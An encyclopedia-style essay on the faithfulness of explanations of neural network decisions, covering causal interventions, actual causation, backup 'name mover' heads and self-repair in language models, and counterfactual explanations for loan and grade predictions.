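# What makes an explanation of a neural network's decision faithful

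## Neural network decisions and the idea of a faithful explanation

A faithful explanation of a neural network's decision accurately describes how the network reached it. The idea belongs to the field called explainable AI or interpretability, which studies systems whose rules no person wrote. Engineers specify how a network learns from examples, but they must find out afterwards what it has learned. People use such networks to diagnose skin cancer, inform criminal justice decisions and check facts, and they often want to know the reason for a particular result. Many methods now supply reasons, but these may not match what happened inside the network. Whether they do depends partly on what an explanation has to contain, which philosophers of science have argued about since Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 paper.

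### How a network produces a decision

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe the usual layout as an input layer, a series of hidden layers, and an output layer that gives the prediction. An image or a text enters as a list of numbers. In the simplest design, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number fixed by training), adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next.

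The last layer gives each possible answer a score. A network that sorts images into classes normally outputs the class with the highest score. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, outputs one, adds it to the text and runs again. In this literature, "decision" means the resulting output, which may be a class, a next token, or a longer answer built token by token, and does not imply that the network deliberates.

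Researchers who have a model's files know every weight, can compute every activation exactly, and can change any of them at any moment to arbitrary precision, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare this to a physicist who can see and move each atom at will. This access does not by itself produce understanding, and Páez gives one reason in *Axe the X in XAI*. When a system is nonlinear, how much one input matters varies with what the other inputs are, so one can't consider them separately as in a linear system. Anyone explaining a network to a person therefore has to select and simplify, and can do so badly.

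### What one may want explained

An explanation answers a why-question. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans, and *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies these terms to AI. The explanandum is easy to leave vague when explaining a neural network. For example, in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking".

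One may ask why the model produced "barking", or why it produced "barking" rather than "crying". According to that paper, methods that address the first question usually give most weight to the word just before the gap, here "from", while the second, contrastive question brings out more informative factors. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) measures the contrast as the score of the actual word minus the score of the alternative, and credits each input word with its contribution to that difference.

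An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose "from" adds 3 to the scores of both "barking" and "crying", since the grammar calls for an "-ing" form either way, while "dog" adds 2 to "barking" and nothing to "crying". For the plain question, "from" is the leading factor. For the contrastive question, "from" contributes 3 − 3 = 0 and "dog" contributes 2 − 0 = 2. Both answers are correct, but giving one in reply to the other question misleads the listener.

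An explanation can also address a pattern across many decisions, such as why the model completes sentences about animals with verbs that suit the animal across hundreds of prompts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so an account that holds for sentences about dogs may fail for sentences about violins. The common labels "local" and "global" do not help much here, because Páez uses "global" for attempts to explain the entire model, whereas *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) uses it for explanations of any group of inputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a better rule in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, where they ask researchers to specify the explanandum precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation an explanation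 must capture.

The explanations themselves come in several forms:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output.
- A selected input passage marks the words or phrases that supposedly carried the decision.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour.
- An algorithm states, in steps that a person could follow or run as a program, what the network computes.
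- A self-explanation is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output, including any reasoning it wrote before the answer.

A fact-checking example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) shows how much an explanation's form matters, even for the same decision. The claim concerns the Rodney King riots. An attribution over single words might rank "Rodney", "California" and "USA" highest. A method that selects phrases might instead pair "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which shows how the evidence bears on the claim.

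Mechanistic interpretability studies circuits and algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases. Researchers first look for the smallest part of the network that preserves the behaviour when they ablate the rest, that is, remove it or replace it with a neutral value. They then try to work out what that part computes, but finding the part does not guarantee that they will succeed.

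### Faithful and plausible

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language processing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator trained on explanations that people have written. It learns to produce sentences that people find convincing, but nothing in its training guarantees that those sentences match what the model did. A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case,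 because it has legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg also deny that an explanation's usefulness is evidence of its faithfulness. They illustrate this with an invented system that colours the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their results improve. Yet they learn nothing from the colours about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. That seems right for judgements made by eye, but it doesn't rule out experiments on the model, even though people design and interpret those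 too.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Critics who look for a counterexample will therefore find one, and every method will fail a yes-or-no standard. They propose grading methods by model and task (a method might do well enough on film reviews and badly on question answering) or by region of the input space, down to a single decision. Both the contrast between faithfulness and plausibility and the idea of degrees remain in use, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts them unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg left the actual scale to later work, and the metrics researchers have built since then do not reliably agree.

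A scale of faithfulness would have to distinguish omission from error. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, conflates the two when she argues that explanations of complex models "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would equal the model. Freiesleben and König (2023) argue more convincingly in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that simple explanations "do nothing wrong" by leaving out some aspects of the model, since they still describe others. A road map without contour lines, for example, is incomplete but not false. But to judge whether an omission is serious, one has to know what the explanation was supposed to include.

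### Faithful to the model and true of the world

A perfectly faithful explanation may reveal nothing about the world outside the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on images held back from training, but explanation methods showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish the left side of the image from the right. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so details specific to a source helped predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations were still faithful because they accurately showed a bad basis for the networks' predictions, and users should want that accuracy.

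Oh and Jin then consider two models, neither of which relies on a bad reason. Both agree with some natural phenomenon on every possible input, but only the first has internal structure that matches the phenomenon's own. Similarly, one program may multiply by repeated addition while another looks up the product in a table. Reliability compares a model's outputs with outcomes in the world, so both models are perfectly reliable. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, so a correct explanation of either model is perfectly faithful. Only the first model's explanation also describes how the phenomenon works, but a scientist can't tell which model she has from any combination of reliability and faithfulness scores, because both models score the same.

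Oh and Jin accept that if engineers built the right structure into the network beforehand, a faithful explanation would describe the phenomenon, but they argue that the knowledge would have come from the engineers' assumption and not from the explanation. Their argument is sound, though it applies only to people who study a model to learn about the world, not to those who want to understand the model itself. The first group can still treat what they find as a hypothesis and test it independently, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Freiesleben and König attribute much of the confusion in the field to researchers who do not say whether they are explaining the model's prediction or the thing it predicts.

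### Causal models and interventions

The evidence that the X-ray networks used the markers came from an experiment in which researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image. The output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. Causal models give a precise way to say what such an experiment establishes.

In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a model of this kind consists of variables, which can take different values, and equations that state how each variable depends on its immediate causes. A small example needs only two variables. Let S = 1 if Suzy throws a rock and S = 0 if she does not. Let W = 1 if the window breaks and W = 0 if it stays whole. If her aim is perfect and nothing else threatens the window, the model has one equation:

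W = S

In a causal model, W = S cannot be rewritten as S = W, as it could in ordinary algebra, because the variable on the left depends on the variable on the right. The difference shows under an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation in force. If someone holds Suzy's arm, so that S = 0, the equation for W still applies and the window stays whole. If someone instead breaks the window with a hammer, W = 1 replaces W = S, and S keeps whatever value it had. Breaking the window does not make Suzy throw a rock, even though a broken window is evidence that she threw one.

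Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal analysis. Every activation is a variable, and the weights and nonlinear function supply its equation. A medical trial can only try to approximate an intervention by randomly assigning who gets the drug, but a researcher with access to a network can overwrite one activation during a run, let the later layers compute as usual, and read off the result.

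### What the definition leaves open

Suppose a network labels an X-ray positive and a doctor asks how it reached that decision. One accurate answer lists every weight and every input value, along with the rule that the network picks the label with the highest score. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher have defended this type of answer as a genuine explanation. Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers. Anyone with the model's files can verify them, but the list still doesn't help the doctor, because it only reproduces the network she asked about. A shorter answer might be that a marker in the corner of the image raised the score, that the label would have been negative with a different marker, or that a certain group of neurons responded to the marker and passed the result on to the output. All of these answers could be true of the same decision.

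Jacovi and Goldberg saw this difficulty and asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. They found that existing tests rested on unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two multiplication programs are a counterexample to that assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which calls the 2020 framework under-specified in its operational details, proposes instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. These standards can conflict. An observer who is told that the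 table-lookup program works by repeated addition will predict every product correctly but be wrong about every step.

The causal vocabulary doesn't decide between them either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal models presuppose that causes make a difference to their effects, and philosophers who understand causation in terms of processes or mechanisms start from a different assumption. An explanation that is "accurate about how the model decided" must report only what is true, but that requirement doesn't specify which facts it must report.

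## Explanation as finding what made a difference

Many philosophers hold that to explain an outcome is to find what made a difference to it. On this view, the laterality marker explains the X-ray network's positive label if a different marker would have led to a negative one. The day the network ran does not explain the label, which would have been the same on any other day. James Woodward and Michael Strevens have each made this idea exact. Woodward looks at what happens when someone changes a factor, and Strevens at what happens when someone drops the factor from the description of the causes. Both accounts have difficulty with systems that contain a backup, as some language models do.

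### Changing a factor

In Woodward's account (2003), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises it, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions on the intervention:

- It alone determines the value of X.
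- It does not affect Y by a route that avoids X.
- It does not result from something that affects Y by a route that avoids X.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except those that lie between X and Y.

A doctor who gives patients a useless drug violates the second condition if the doctor's attention alone helps them recover. Overwriting an activation in a neural network meets all four conditions, because the researcher's code sets the value and can affect the output only through that activation.

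This condition picks out what philosophers call total causes, and it misses influences that cancel. Suppose Z = X and Y = 2X − 2Z. Raising X by 1 adds 2 to Y directly and subtracts 2 through Z, so Y stays at 0 for every value of X. Woodward therefore also defines a direct cause, and Millière and Buckner apply that definition to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables stay fixed. In the example, if Z stays at 0, raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 2, so X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

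To explain an outcome, in Woodward's sense, one needs a true causal generalisation and the actual values from which the outcome follows. Together they must also show how the outcome would have differed if the values had been different. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since he would not get pregnant without them either. (An explanation that gives only the nearest alternative, the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, conveys part of this information.)

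### Removing detail

Strevens's *Depth* (2008) starts instead with everything that causally influenced the outcome. If a rock breaks a window, the full physical story includes the rock's exact mass, speed and spin. The premises of this story entail that the window breaks, and the derivation follows the order in which the causes acted. Strevens then removes or weakens each premise as long as the rest still entail the outcome. The rock's spin is removed, and its exact speed becomes "fast enough". The premises that remain describe what made a difference. Much more detail remains if the outcome to be explained is the precise pattern of cracks. This procedure also removes the man's birth control pills from the explanation of why he did not become pregnant, because the remaining premises entail that outcome without them.

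This is a reason to reject the complete list of weights and activations as an answer to the doctor who asked about the X-ray. Most of the values could have been slightly different without changing the network's choice of the positive label, so Strevens's procedure would replace them with less precise descriptions.

The procedure needs a stopping rule, because "a rock or a sonic boom struck the window" is weaker than "a rock struck the window" and still entails the breakage. Strevens requires the processes that an explanation groups together to be close in their fundamental physics, a property he calls cohesion. Critics find cohesion vague. The philosopher Angela Potochnik also objects that biologists accept the same equations as explaining both lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies, which have little physics in common. That dispute is mostly about the right level of description,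 which is a separate requirement on explanations. But cohesion is also needed to handle cases with backups.

### A network with a backup

The following invented network has one input, x, and two neurons, m (the main one) and b (the backup). The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero.

m = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(1 − m)

y = m + b

The decision is "yes" when y is at least 1. The table gives the results of three runs at x = 1.

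| Run | m | b | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Delete m | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Hold b at 0 and delete m | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

In the ordinary run, m supplies the whole score. Deleting m still doesn't change the decision, because b rises from 0 to 1 and makes up for the lost score. This is preemption, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes as a case where a backup process masks the outcome's dependence on its actual cause. Someone who ran only the first two rows would conclude that m had nothing to do with the decision.

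Woodward's condition for a total cause leads to that conclusion because the equations simplify to y = max(m, 1), so no intervention on m alone can change the decision. The condition for a direct cause correctly counts m as a cause, since deleting m while holding b at 0 changes the decision. But it also counts b, since changing b from 1 to 0 while holding m at 0 changes the decision too. This describes the wiring accurately but doesn't distinguish the neuron that produced this "yes" from the one that was idle.

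Strevens's procedure also goes wrong at first. The equations for b and y entail a "yes" for any value of m, so one can remove m = 1 from the explanation, even though m caused the "yes". The remaining explanation is that one route or the other brings the score up to 1. Strevens can reject this either-or explanation only by insisting that the two routes are too dissimilar to group together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the same problem for two people who throw rocks at a bottle, where one rock arrives just before the other. To keep the late throw from counting as a cause, Strevens must treat the two throws as physically dissimilar, even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. The *Notes* ask for a more principled basis for such judgements. Woodward co-wrote the entry, so it is not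 neutral, but the request is fair. The basis is even less clear for neural networks, because fundamental physics doesn't help us judge whether two neurons do similar things.

### Actual causation

What the example needs is an account of which factors caused one particular outcome. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

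1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is a set W of variables such that, if one holds W at its actual values and changes X to some other value, the outcome does not happen.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. (X may be several variables together, and no smaller group of them may meet the first two conditions.)

If W is empty, the second condition is the "but-for" test from law, which requires that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. The definition also covers some causes that fail this test, because W need not be empty. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives,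 so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of facts to hold fixed makes the bottle's breaking depend on it.

The third row of the table is this test. The backup neuron b had an actual value of 0, so we can hold it at 0, and the decision then depends on m. Deleting b while holding m at its actual value of 1 changes nothing, so b was not a cause of this decision. At x = 0, b is the cause instead, since m is 0, b is 1, and deleting b turns "yes" into "no".

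The 2015 version restricts W to its actual values, while the earlier versions also let W take values it never had, which produced odd results. In a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, one person loads a gun for a second person, who does not fire it, and a third person shoots a prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the prisoner's death, since one may imagine that the second person fired and the third did not. Under the 2015 definition, loading that gun is not a cause, because only actual values are allowed.

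Geneticists use a similar procedure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they suspect that a second gene takes over when they disable the first, they keep the second inactive and vary the first. They also disable the first and vary the second. So the test is useful in experimental science as well as in philosophers' examples, and it's easier to carry out in a neural network than in a cell.

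### Objections to the definition

The verdict depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the rock throwing records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), conclude that a model of preemption must contain a variable whose value shows which cause was at work, such as whether Billy's rock hit. In the backup network that variable is b. A researcher who left it out would write y = max(m, 1) and find that m was not a cause. Researchers can inspect every activation in a real network, which makes the choice of variables less arbitrary than it is for rocks, but they must still decide whether the variables should be single neurons, larger components or whole layers.

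A harder objection is that the backup network's decision is "yes" for every input, so it is strange to say that x = 1 caused it. Yet x = 1 is a cause under the definition, because if b is held at 0, changing x to 0 makes y fall to 0. The philosopher Ned Hall has an example with the same structure, in which an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for whether the train is on the left track and another for whether it is on the right, flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival under the definition.

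Halpern replies that we should disregard situations less normal than the actual one, and that a train failing to take the left track when the switch points left is abnormal. Applied to the network, this reply would rule out too many causes. The values m = 0 and b = 0 never occur together in an ordinary run, so if their abnormality showed that x = 1 was not a cause, it would also show that m = 1 was not a cause. It seems better to accept the odd verdict and report both that the input produced the "yes" through m on this run and that every other input would also have produced a "yes".

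Halpern also relies on normality for a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote is a cause of the survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

Some critics doubt the whole approach. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) complain that researchers propose a definition to fit the known examples, meet a new counterexample, and revise. The examples mostly use variables with two values, so they provide less evidence about how the definitions handle activations, which take many values. Halpern concedes that he knows no way to show that a definition is the right one, only that it is useful. Deciding whether a single variable is a cause is also NP-complete, so no known method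 does it quickly in every large model, because the number of possible sets W doubles with each added variable.

The conclusion about m still holds, because it follows from the network's arithmetic. But the claim "m caused the decision" is incomplete unless the researcher also states which variables are in the model and which values they held fixed.

### When two causes are each enough

In overdetermination, unlike in preemption, both causes are active at once and either would have been enough. Suppose two neurons compute the same thing, a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x), and again y = a₁ + a₂ with a threshold of 1. At x = 1 the score is 2. Deleting either neuron lowers the score to 1, which is still a "yes". Holding the other neuron at its actual value no longer reveals that the deleted one mattered, because that value is 1 and is enough by itself. Only deleting both turns the decision into a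 "no".

Halpern's example of this structure is a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match. Under the 2015 definition, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Under the earlier versions, each is a cause, because they let us suppose that the other was absent. The 2015 verdict also changes if the model records whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both. We can then hold "match alone" at its actual value, false, which makes lightning a cause by itself. Strevens's procedure can end with an explanation that cites a₁ or one that cites a₂, depending on which of the two is removed first.

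Which experiment one needs matters more than whether to say "cause" or "part of a cause". In another of Halpern's examples, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is. If it takes 50, neither company is a but-for cause alone, but the two together are. Similarly, when a network adds up contributions and compares the sum with a threshold, whether deleting a neuron changes the decision can depend on the threshold, even if every neuron's contribution stays the same.

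### Backups in language models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known backups in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, which averaged 3.56. They looked for the attention heads responsible for this preference. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers.

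Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, but only along the paths that led to the final scores without passing through another head. The other heads therefore kept their values from the original run, much as b stays at 0 in the third row of the table. The three heads that stood out attended to the name that had appeared only once and copied it to the output. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads.

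They then knocked out all three together by replacing their outputs with averages, and recomputed the rest of the network. The score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effect and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like Name Movers, while the other four had done other things, such as attending to both names equally. Both measurements were correct, even though the three heads looked like the main source of the answer in the first test and almost dispensable in the second.

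The discovery led Wang and colleagues to require that a circuit be complete, meaning that it should still perform like the whole model after they remove the same heads from both. They illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, but the model still works without it, so neither is the whole explanation. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference.

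Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns to cope without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. Researchers now call this phenomenon self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, 2024) studies it further.

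Those experiments all damaged the network first, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in undamaged networks in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total, and they compared what neighbouring layers added across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

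Ablation is harder to interpret when a later layer partly cancels an earlier layer's contribution, even where no backup exists. If a layer adds 10 in some direction and the next layer subtracts 3, deleting the first layer's contribution may also remove the correction, so the total changes by 7 instead of 10. This pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found there.

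### How far such cases mislead

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that cases like these bias interpretability research in a predictable direction. Most causal methods change one component at a time and keep those that noticeably affect the output, so they tend to miss redundant components. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these methods will miss those kinds more often. Mueller thinks that in a case of preemption, ablation finds the working cause and misses only the backup. This is true when the backup compensates only partially or when the researcher keeps it from responding. In the backup network, the backup compensates fully, so simple deletion misses m as well.

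Mueller's other concern is that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder. The backup network has the same structure at x = 0, where b depends on x and the decision depends on b, but the decision does not depend on x. A method that keeps only the components that affect the final output can therefore leave out how the network computed its intermediate outputs.

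In Mueller's example, Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a feature for "next in the sequence" but none of the features that led to it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This search found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. But the resulting circuit was larger and included irrelevant features, such as one for numbered citations.

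Mueller argues that the problem with yes-or-no causes still arises in networks, even though effects there come in degrees, because researchers usually set a threshold and keep whatever exceeds it. He is more cautious about overdetermination than about preemption. The evidence for simultaneous duplicates is much weaker than the evidence for backups. As of 2024, nobody had shown a group of components in a large language model that were fully redundant while all active. More often, each component adds something measurable, which single ablations will find.

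Mueller thinks researchers should keep using counterfactual tests, since they are unusually easy to run on networks. He recommends using more varied inputs, ablating components already found to see what takes over, and activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. Activation would expose the duplicates a₁ and a₂, because at x = 0 switching on either one turns "no" into "yes". It would not expose m, because the backup network already decides "yes" at every input. Exposing m requires holding b fixed. Testing every combination of components would catch both cases, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2 followed by 43 zeros. Mueller instead suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time and can miss components that matter only in combination.

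## Explanation as saying what would have changed the decision

An ablation can show that a decision depended on some neuron, but a person who was denied a loan usually wants to know what would have got it approved. On the counterfactual account, which is already part of Woodward's theory, explaining an outcome means saying how it would have changed if things had been different. But things could have been different in many ways, and an explanation can mention only a few.

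### The nearest possible world

David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of such statements in *Causation* (1973). He ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. One event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other.

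In these statements, a change must affect only what comes after it. Suppose an input switches on two neurons, p and q, in the same layer, and neither affects the other. If we inferred that the input must have been different for p to be off, we could conclude that q would have been off too, and so wrongly treat q as depending on p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis rules out this inference by keeping the past as it was and supposing a small "miracle" that breaks the laws of nature at one point. Overwriting p's activation in a network is similar, because it leaves the input and q unchanged.

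Lewis does not say exactly how to weigh one similarity against another, and thinks that no correct analysis could remove the vagueness. When several worlds tie for closest, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all of them. Philosophers have since mostly turned to causal models, partly because of preemption, but anyone who explains a decision by its nearest alternative still has to define "nearest".

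### Why this rather than that

A contrastive question, like the one about "barking" rather than "crying", can provide part of the answer. Even a plain question may imply a contrast. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) cites Bas van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which may mean why Adam rather than someone else ate it, or why he ate the apple rather than something else.

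Lipton's *Making a Difference* calls the alternative a foil. The foil can be compatible with what happened. A drought explains why India had a famine in one year rather than in other years. A failure to store food explains why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not.

Lewis proposed in 1986 that one explains why E happened rather than F by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton looks instead for a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, the event that did not happen. This works well when the two cases differ in one respect, but Lipton leaves open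 what to say when they differ in several, as two loan applicants usually do.

A foil also makes the question easier to answer. Asking why a runner won partly means asking what would have been different earlier if she had lost, and there are too many ways to lose. Asking why she won rather than one particular rival narrows these down and holds fixed whatever the two runners had in common. Lipton points out that if a car belches black smoke, a full list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke may not help the owner, because the car needs many of them to run at all. A complete list of a network's weights likewise doesn't show which part would have had to be different for the decision to change.

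### Answering more what-if questions

Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski build on Woodward's idea by proposing that an explanation is better the more what-if questions it lets people answer.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan when

0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings ≥ 50,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 40 scores 40, so the model rejects the application. "You would have succeeded with an income of 60" correctly answers one what-if question, but it doesn't tell the applicant what would happen with an income of 50 and savings of 50. The inequality answers both questions, and every other question about these two amounts, so on this view it is the better explanation.

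A count of the what-if questions an explanation answers should include only those that a person can answer using it. Otherwise, the full list of a neural network's weights would rank above any other explanation, since a computer can use it to answer every what-if question about the output. Some questions also matter more than others, and Harding and colleagues argue that their importance depends on what the listener already knows. In their example, Alice explains her tan by saying that she has just been in Rome. That is a good explanation for Bob if he didn't know about the trip, but a poor one if he knows that it rained in Rome all week.

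### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the counterfactual account into a method for explaining models. Their explanations state the relevant values in a person's data and the other values that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

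To find such a statement for an input x and a desired output y′, they look for a new input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises an input whose output misses the target, and the second penalises an input that is far from the original. The method raises λ, the weight of the first term, until the output is close enough to y′. It changes the input and keeps the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Because the search can get stuck, the method starts it from several random points, keeps the best result, and may offer the others as alternatives. You can check that x′ gives the stated output by running the model on it, but it's harder to check that no nearer input would have done so.

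Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. The answer for the same student depended on how they measured the size of a change. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a huge change in the average counted as a small one. Adjusting for each feature's spread changed the answer to 2.9 and 34.1. Their preferred measure left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

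### What could justify a distance

The preferred measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (a typical distance from the median), then adds up the results. Minimizing it tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow. In the loan example, suppose this deviation is 10 for income and 20 for savings. The table compares three changes that would each bring the applicant's score to exactly 50.

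| Change | Total change | Straight-line distance | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Savings +20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Both +10 | 20 | 14.1 | 1.5 |

The three tie on total change, as does any other way of dividing 20 between income and savings. The change to both is the smallest by straight-line distance, at √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The change to savings is the smallest by the weighted total, but the change to income would be if the two deviations were swapped. When total change is the measure, the statement "if the model had approved the loan, the applicant would have had a higher income" is false under Lewis's rule for ties, because only the savings are higher in one of the nearest cases.

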